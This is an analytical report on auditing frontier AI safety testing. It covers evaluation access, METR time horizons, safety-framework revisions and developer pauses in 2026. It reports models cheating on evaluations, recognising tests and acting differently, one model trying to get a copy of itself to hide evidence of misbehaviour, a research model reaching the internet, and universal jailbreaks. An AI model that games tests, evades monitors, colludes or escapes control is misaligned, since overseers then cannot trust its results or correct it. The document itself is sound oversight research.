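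Outside tests are usually narrow. UK AISI spent its three days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research, and it warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. It tested an early version of the model, but later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final one. Observers need a statement like this whenever the tested and final versions differ. Anthropic tested several checkpoints for dangerous capabilities and used the highest score any of them achieved. This is a cautious way to measure ability, but it wouldn't reveal a change in behaviour that came after the last test.

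### How much of the model testers can examine

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access. At Level 1 (*black-box* access), testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. They can also use versions without safety training, and they get basic information such as the instructions the developer gives the model. At Level 2 (*grey-box* access), testers can retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers, and the developer explains in detail how it ran its own tests. At Level 3 (*white-box* access), testers get a full view of the model's internal activity and the developer's complete test reports.

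Deeper access to a model can save testers time. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer an average of once in 1,000 tries. A tester who can only collect answers has a 37 percent chance of missing it in 1,000 tries. If the tester can also see the model's probabilities, they can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access or better information can partly make up for a short testing window, but they don't think either can replace time altogether, because testers need time to use what they receive. Information also can't replace access to the model, because a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be very hard to find from outside, even for a tester who has read all the training data.

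All three levels also include the benchmark of 20 business days, so a tester with grey-box access to a model can still fall short of Level 1 because they had too little time. The sheet should therefore have separate entries for time, model access and information. If an auditor writes only "Level 1" or "Level 2", readers can't tell which of the three was lacking.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, what METR calls a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. Customers get much less, but Charnock and colleagues would still class METR's access as black-box. When UK AISI tests a model, it can switch off the developer's filters against cyberattacks, so its results reflect what the model can do without them. Charnock and colleagues report that no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model as of January 2026. They consider Level 2 access clearly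 feasible for developers.

### Tests hard enough to show a limit

A test *bounds* a capability if it is hard enough that failing it shows a limit on what the model can do. The failure has to come from a lack of ability, not from a filter blocking the answer or testers giving the model poor tools.

Cybersecurity tests show how this headroom gets used up. In UK AISI results reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 99 percent of practitioner-level tasks, so those tasks could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 on 48.6 percent, which left room to measure a stronger model, but one released later in 2026 may have used up that room too.

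In February, Anthropic had already called all its own cyber tests saturated and said they could no longer track progress. Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all the problems in one set with 30 attempts at each, and 66 percent of another set on the first attempt. A score of 66 percent seems to leave some room for improvement, so an observer should record the score and the number of attempts as well as the developer's verdict.

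Anthropic had planned to rule out a more serious capability, fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, if a model scored below certain thresholds. Opus 4.6 also roughly reached those thresholds. Anthropic still ruled the capability out, relying mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. In one test, an experimental set of tools had more than doubled the model's performance.

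Sixteen answers are so few that, even if 17 percent of the staff had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of that size would have had about a 5 percent chance of including none of them. The main problem is that people may not judge such things well, and a larger survey would not solve it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points to research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

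In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process behind it was breaking down. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence. Anthropic may well have been right to release the model, but its tests were no longer the reason to think so.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of capability is the *time horizon*, which expresses the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve, which has this form:

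P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human time, so it is not the time a model can work unsupervised. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

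METR can estimate a model's horizon, h, only if its collection includes enough tasks that the model fails. The collection had enough such tasks in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon METR estimated at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in June it tested two models whose horizons its tasks could not bound.

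One was Mythos 5, which solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR found no upper limit and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find one. METR judged that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on the general trend in AI progress and on limited evidence from Anthropic.

The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or breaks the rules of a task instead of solving it. In one case, the model obtained hidden code containing the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

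| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time human work. A model that takes an answer might have been able to work it out itself, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

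On the sheet, the conclusion for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be "bounded by the test", and for both June models "inferred from other evidence". Testing headroom at METR therefore shrank within about seven months, and the access windows alone would not have revealed it. The main cause seems to be that the models improved faster than METR could produce harder tasks, rather than that testing got shorter. Long tasks are slow to produce because timing one expert on a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks, and METR needs many such tasks. Money from the boom could pay for them, but evaluators would have to start work on them well before the model arrives.

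### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

A model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave better during the test. UK AISI measured this ability in several Claude models. Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5, so an observer who tracked only these remarks would have recorded an improvement. But when testers asked about a single interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised it as a test 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. When given a pair of conversations, it picked out the test 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.5 and 50 percent for guessing.

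Apollo tested the same model and saw a high rate of spontaneous remarks. The rate evidently depends on the scenarios, so an observer can compare it between models only if the tester used the same scenarios for each.

Apollo gave no assessment because of these remarks. It had found no egregious misbehaviour, but it did not think good behaviour in its tests was much evidence either way. Suppose, for example, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous tendencies, that a model without them always passes, and that the developer reports a pass. If a dangerous model would pass only 20 percent of the time, the pass reduces the chance of danger to about 2 percent. If a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass 95 percent of the time, the same reported pass reduces the chance only to about 9.5 percent.

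OpenAI's models raise the same problem. In June 2026, METR observed substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. There is less evidence that models deliberately underperform. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its earlier tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

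Cheating on a test makes a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat on its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1 percent. UK AISI treats its rates as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and it thinks the way a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

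When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. UK AISI therefore has people review the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. This review delays results, and UK AISI warned that faster release cycles could leave evaluators too little time for it. Without the review, testers could still produce a score, but nobody would know how much of it came from cheating.

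Anthropic has described similar pressure on its own staff, who used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to find and fix faults in the software that was testing it. Anthropic thought the risk was small for this model because it had found no sign of dangerous hidden goals. But it warned that, with schedules still compressed, teams might accept changes to test software without fully understanding them. Outsiders can't see this shortcut in test dates or scores, so an auditor should ask which parts of the testing the model helped run.

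### Deeper access and stronger safeguards

Other evidence suggests that testing has become more informative. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an automated review of the model's reasoning to help check whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and concluded that this was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could make METR's results misleading. Later that year, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR non-public material for a review of the argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk from automated research (METR, 2026).

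Reading a model's written reasoning helps testers detect cheating, even though models can cheat without mentioning it. METR found in 2025 that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. A simple shortcut may need no written reasoning. Testers can therefore trust this method more for complicated schemes than for quick cheats, as long as developers don't train models to make their reasoning look better.

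METR learned things from OpenAI's incident data that none of its own tests could have shown. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed the misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, since this suggested that OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR also said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Observers need to know whether monitoring stayed the same before they read a fall in reported misbehaviour as an improvement.

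METR's independence has limits. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. METR had seen confidential information about GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked those that depended on the confidential material. The sheet should note who had final approval over publication.

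UK AISI has measured the safeguards margin by how long its expert took to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. It compared two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

That comparison probably overstates the improvement. The expert defeated the earlier model with a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding it. Both tests also concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily. UK AISI found much less progress on other dangers and for some other developers' models, and it has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. Still, safeguards have improved substantially where developers have worked on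 them. UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, and it attributes differences in resistance mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. This supports the idea that money can widen the safeguards margin if developers choose to spend it on defences.

Anthropic described the safeguards on Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as having a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks". This is the clearest case of a developer describing a particular model in terms of safety margins. Because the wider margin is temporary, the entry on the sheet needs a date. Anthropic could later relax the safeguards without releasing a new model. The entry also needs a measurement of the margin, ideally the expert-hours needed to jailbreak the model for the same kind of harmful request before and after the change.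 A scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, like the one Anthropic drafted earlier that year, would also help, since a seven-hour attack that extracts one harmless answer matters less than one that works on everything.

### Scoring two releases

Suppose a regulator wants to compare the testing of two models, Release A and Release B, that each pose five serious risks. Two outside testers examined Release A for 20 days, working 8 hours a day. They had black-box access to an early checkpoint, which the developer later compared with the final version. They tested for four of the five risks, but only one test was hard enough to support a conclusion. Four testers examined Release B for 5 days. They had grey-box access to the released version and tested for only two risks, but reached a conclusion on both.

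The regulator scores each entry from 0 to 1. Twenty business days earn full marks for time, and 400 expert-hours earn full marks for effort. Black-box access scores 0.2, as in Mehta's provisional scheme, and grey-box access scores 0.6. The released version scores 1, and an earlier version with a published comparison scores 0.5.

| Entry | Release A: long and shallow | Release B: short and deep |
|---|---|---|
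| Time | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Expert-hours | 0.80 (320 hours) | 0.40 (160 hours) |
| Risks covered | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Depth of access | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Version tested | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Tests that reached a conclusion | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **0.59** | **0.61** |
| **Average, first three entries weighted triple** | **0.73** | **0.48** |
| **Average, last three entries weighted triple** | **0.45** | **0.74** |

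With equal weights, the two releases are practically tied. A regulator who cares most about the amount of testing would prefer A, and one who cares most about its quality would prefer B. Anyone who uses such a score should publish the weights before seeing the releases, so that they can't choose weights to get the answer they want.

An average also lets a high score in one entry hide a gap in another. Release B's deep access provides no evidence about the three risks that nobody tested. A more informative measure is the number of risks for which a tester reached a conclusion that applies to the released model. Release A has one at most, since its testers used an earlier version, and Release B has two. Neither developer has outside evidence on most of the risks, and a regulator choosing between the releases would need to know which risks lack it. If B's testers left out cyberattacks and its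 model is unusually good at them, A could be the safer release despite its weaker tests.

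## Tracking changes in the rules, and delays made for safety

A regulator who finds that nobody tested a model for a serious risk still has to find out whether the developer's own rules required the test, and those rules change. If a building's owner could lower the load a beam must hold from 8 tonnes to 6, a beam that holds 7 would go from failing to passing with a tonne to spare, without getting any stronger. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so they can likewise lower a requirement, do less to meet it, and still report a comfortable safety margin. An observer can detect this only by comparing successive versions of the framework.

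### Comparing two versions

The comparison should use the full text of both versions, because a developer's summary of its changes may be incomplete. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped the requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this.

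For each version, the observer records the capability threshold that triggers a rule, how often the developer tests for it, the safeguard it then requires, who can waive the requirement, and whether a rival's conduct can loosen it. The observer then imagines one particular model and works out what the developer would have to do under the old and new versions. The change is *stricter* if the new version would require more, *looser* if it would require less, and *unclear* if the answer depends on a term the developer hasn't defined. It helps to have two people code the changes separately and mark any disagreement as unclear.

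### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The April 2025 revision added a clause that lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model that has a dangerous capability but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

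OpenAI reasons that once criminals can get a dangerous capability elsewhere, guarding one more source of it prevents less harm. But the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to its least careful rival. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to defeat OpenAI's safeguards and 2 hours to defeat a rival's. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards until they took only 3 hours to defeat, if it judged the extra risk small. If a third developer released a similar model with safeguards that took half an hour to defeat, OpenAI could lower its own again. The announcement is the most useful condition for an observer, because OpenAI would break its own rule if it used the clause without announcing it.

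Other changes are harder to code. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company applied this standard in September 2026 when it cleared Astra, a model with very strong hacking abilities.

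OpenAI tightened several requirements in 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results. In September OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any leading model's reinforcement learning continues. The effect of that change is unclear until OpenAI turns the guideline into a rule. By November OpenAI had also tightened its review requirements, with one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

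### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared it with the earlier versions. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The new version drops that promise. It also turns some commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

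Anthropic's main reason was competition. If careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the policy text that PC Gamer quoted. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one meant expensive safeguards or a pause.

The events of that month fit the second argument. One of the old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had just concluded that Opus 4.6 lacked this ability, although the model's test scores were no longer enough to rule it out. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic had probably been working on such a large revision for months,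 so the timing doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 caused the change. Still, observers should record the latest test results next to every threshold that a developer loosens.

Anthropic's clause on rivals has gone through three versions. The original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker requirements for future models and strengthens them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

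The promise to pause was therefore always conditional, but many people thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes the company more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without adding anything in return. Even so, they came to view the revision more favourably, mainly because Anthropic also promised regular Risk Reports that explain its decisions to proceed. They prefer an openly weaker policy to a promise the company was unlikely to keep.

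| Clause | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Looser: OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger | Looser: one research threshold removed. Stricter: sabotage by models added |
| Testing and reporting | Looser: fine-tuned models. Unclear: more automated tests, run more often | Stricter: a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Required safeguard | Unclear: "sufficiently minimize" replaces a risk score | Looser: no promise to pause; some future safeguards become recommendations |
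| Who can waive it | No clear change | Stricter: the board and a separate trust must approve reports that justify a model partly by its marginal risk |
| Rivals' conduct | Looser: a rival's weak safeguards can justify weaker ones | Looser: weaker starting point. Stricter: effort to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar |

Counting the stricter and looser changes does not show whether a revision weakened the rules overall. Anthropic's revision has about as many of each, but most of the stricter changes concern reporting and approval, while the looser ones concern what Anthropic must do when a model becomes dangerous.

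Total scores for frameworks have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had set numerical limits on acceptable risk or said which capabilities would make them pause development. The scores make the frameworks comparable, but they measure what companies write, not what they do. A developer could also gain points for new reports in the same revision that removes a promise to pause.

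### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

Delays can show whether a developer puts safety before its schedule, but a company can also present an ordinary delay as caution. An observer should therefore find out what triggered the delay, what work it stopped, what the company lost by it and who outside the company confirmed it.

OpenAI's August slowdown had two triggers: the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra, a model then still in development. On 7 August OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development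 until it had the right safeguards.

This is some of the best evidence that a written rule can stop work at an AI developer. OpenAI also slowed down before it was sure, based on preliminary evaluations.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as whatever it monitors. That extra computing will continue long after the pause.

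OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests in tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of cases, and Astra in none.

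These results don't show what the pause itself achieved, because Astra is a different model and OpenAI changed its training in several ways at once. The second result would also be weaker evidence if Astra recognised the test. OpenAI decided for itself when the threshold applied, when the safeguards were sufficient and when to resume.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, described this as the company's second training pause in three months. The two pauses show that OpenAI was willing to stop work, but the safeguards it added in August did not prevent another escape.

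### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced three delays at Anthropic in an essay. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improved. It had also moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. And after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research to improve future models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

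Headlines tended to merge the three. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the pause on releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) led with the training delay. A pause on releases protects the public from misuse but doesn't stop staff from using the unreleased models. A training delay affects a model that doesn't yet exist.

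| Delay | Trigger | What it stopped | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | No total; monitoring uses about 20 percent extra computing power |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | Not stated |
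| Anthropic, release pause | Misuse classifiers not good enough | General release of new frontier models | Some launches postponed |
| Anthropic, training delay | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next generation | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | A step towards Amodei's proposed speed limit | Use of new frontier models in capability research | Two weeks for each such model |

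For all five delays, the public evidence comes mainly from the company itself. The release pause is especially hard to check because Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. About seven weeks had passed between Opus 5.5 and the 5.2 models without any announced pause, so a similar gap after 9 November would look normal from outside. To measure the pause, an observer would need to know which models were ready and when Anthropic would otherwise have released them.

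Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused the training delay, which seems true only in a narrow sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down, and urged every leading developer to act as if it had happened to them (Amodei, 2026). The other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. By November Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for a dramatic speed-up. Under version 3.0 of its rules, this obliged it only to pursue the goals in a published safety roadmap. Anthropic therefore did more in November than its weakened rules required, so coding the text of the rules alone would have made its conduct look worse than it was.

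The three delays count against the simplest form of the racing argument, since Anthropic announced them without waiting for rivals to do the same. How strongly they count depends on how much the company gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates a much smaller effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Other research continues in the meantime, so a six-week delay to one training run delays the company by less than six weeks.

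Anthropic's staff changes may be a commitment that demands more of the company. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the teams that build its models. Fortune (2026) had reported in September that about 150 product engineers had also moved to security since April. If these people stay in their new jobs, later system cards should describe more testing and better safeguards, which an outsider could check.

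Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this sometimes happens, but says that at other times the company doesn't do the right thing, or does it because something less visible forced it to. The cause of each delay therefore matters, because a delay forced by the government or by a shortage of computing power is weak evidence of how a company weighs safety against speed.

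### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares were up about 7 percent when the market opened on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and ABC News reported that they closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45. The day's gain was worth about $260 billion at the company's valuation when it first sold shares. The price should have fallen if investors punished caution.

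But one day's rise is weak evidence that investors reward delays made for safety. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were volatile. Over the preceding weekend, unconfirmed rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI. Some investors may have bought because of those rumours, or because the essay also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened, when the news was already public, so other causes may have contributed. Investors who agreed with Lifland that the delay was small had little reason to sell. A better test would take several delays announced by listed developers, subtract the movement of similar companies' shares from the movement of each developer's shares, and check whether the result was usually negative.

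Still, the rise makes it harder for a listed developer to say that its shareholders would never accept a delay. An auditor who hears that excuse can ask the company for evidence.

### Internal use before public release

A long wait before public release can look like a long test even if staff have been using the model from the start. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that the first version of Claude Mythos entered internal use on 24 February 2026 and was still not public four months later. Counting only the days before public release would make Anthropic look very cautious, even though the model could have caused harm inside the company from February onward.

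METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that even before a model is released, staff could misuse it, someone could steal its weights, or it could act against its developer's wishes. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier and to forecast them before training.

Internal models may also run with fewer protections than public ones. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that models which broke into outside systems during tests lacked some of the public versions' safeguards. The sheet for each release should therefore state which safeguards were on during ordinary staff use and during tests.

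METR's review of Anthropic's research provides a rare measurement of the gap between internal and public models. METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* calculates from METR's chart that internal models led public ones by an average of about 5 points on the chart's capability index from late February to late September 2026. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how much danger a point represents, but an observer could track whether the gap grows.

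*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that delaying public release can make things worse if internal use and development continue. The company can use the unreleased model to build a more capable one, while outside researchers, officials and the public know less about what its models can do. The essay accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and its author is far from confident about the overall balance. The disagreement is largely about which danger comes first. Delaying release makes sense to someone who fears AI-assisted attacks next month, but someone who fears that a model will secretly shape its successors will want to delay internal use.

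### Fixed waiting periods

Several people have proposed that developers wait a fixed time before using a new model for research. The proposed waits differ in length, but when the wait begins and what kind of work it blocks may matter more.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum of 10 calendar days that could rise to 90. The developer files a *hash* with an auditor, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the wait ends, staff can use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the developer can't test one version and use another. In an emergency, the auditor could release a single named checkpoint early.

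Anthropic's 14-day wait is narrower because it blocks only research aimed at improving future models. Amodei wants a law that would require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that a developer be allowed to use a model to build its successor only after the public has been using that model for at least 90 days.

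| Proposal | Clock starts | What it blocks | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| annawang, 10 to 90 days | When an auditor receives the hash | All internal use except safety testing | Describe ordinary work as safety testing |
| Anthropic, 14 days | When training ends | Research to improve future models | Decide that the model does not advance the frontier |
| Amodei's proposed law, 60 to 90 days | When the new model is trained | Use in improving future frontier models | Make many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable |
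| Patel, 90 days | At public release | Building the model's successor | Release a weakened version and use the full one inside |

annawang's proposal deals with the trick of many small improvements by comparing each new checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. Ten improvements that each seem minor would then add up to a model that has to wait. It also lets developers continue to train a checkpoint while they test it. If the wait stopped training too, annawang warns, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

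Only Patel's clock starts on a publicly visible date. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the argument for it, which is that public use is less risky than letting a model build its successor, so a developer that doesn't trust a model with public use shouldn't trust it to build its successor either. That seems right for a model that might pursue goals of its own. It is less convincing for a model whose main danger is that strangers could use it to make a weapon, because the developer's staff could use that model without giving strangers access.

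A wait also doesn't guarantee as much testing as its length suggests. Ten calendar days contain six to eight business days, depending on when they start. Anthropic's 14 days contain ten, half the European benchmark, and 60 days contain at least 42. In the earlier example, a tester has a 1-in-40 chance of finding a flaw each day. Working only on business days, one tester would miss it 78 percent of the time in a 14-day wait and about 35 percent of the time in a 60-day wait. But nobody will find the flaw if nobody tests the model during the wait, so any rule should specify who gets access on the first day.

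The waits would slow AI progress by months at most. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates similar delays for earlier milestones, but both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

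A cap on the share of computing power that a developer can use for capability research would avoid disputes about which checkpoint counts as new. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think such a cap is about as good as deployment delays or slightly better, and they would ideally combine the two. To enforce the cap, an auditor would need the company's computing records and a way to tell capability research from safety research.

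### Government testers and embedded evaluators

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, so the period could meet the European benchmark's minimum, but the framework sets only a maximum. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long officials had with each model or what they tested.

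The government has also imposed delays. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6. An observer should list these cases separately from voluntary delays because they show officials' caution rather than the developers'. Government control also does not necessarily cover the models staff use, though *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the June order may have delayed internal use of Anthropic's model as well. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block internal training and internal deployment as well as commercial releases. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature.

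Embedded evaluators could fill in many of the missing dates. These are outside testers who work in a company for a long period with roughly the same access as an employee. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei wrote that by the end of November the company had begun working with them.

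For its autumn review, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation. Using this access, it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Brinton could calculate the gap between internal and public models only because METR had published the dates on which staff got each model.

An embedded evaluator could publish similar dates for each new model: when the final checkpoint was ready, when the 14-day wait began, and when researchers first used the model to improve others. These dates would show whether Anthropic waited the full 14 days. Before relying on them, an outsider should check whether the evaluator needs the company's permission to report a broken commitment, and whether the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the report.

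## Reading incident reports and staff warnings

Thinner safety margins can raise incident counts, but so can wider use, better detection and new reporting laws. For example, if Anthropic's embedded evaluators report incidents well, the number of known incidents at the company will rise even if its models haven't become more dangerous.

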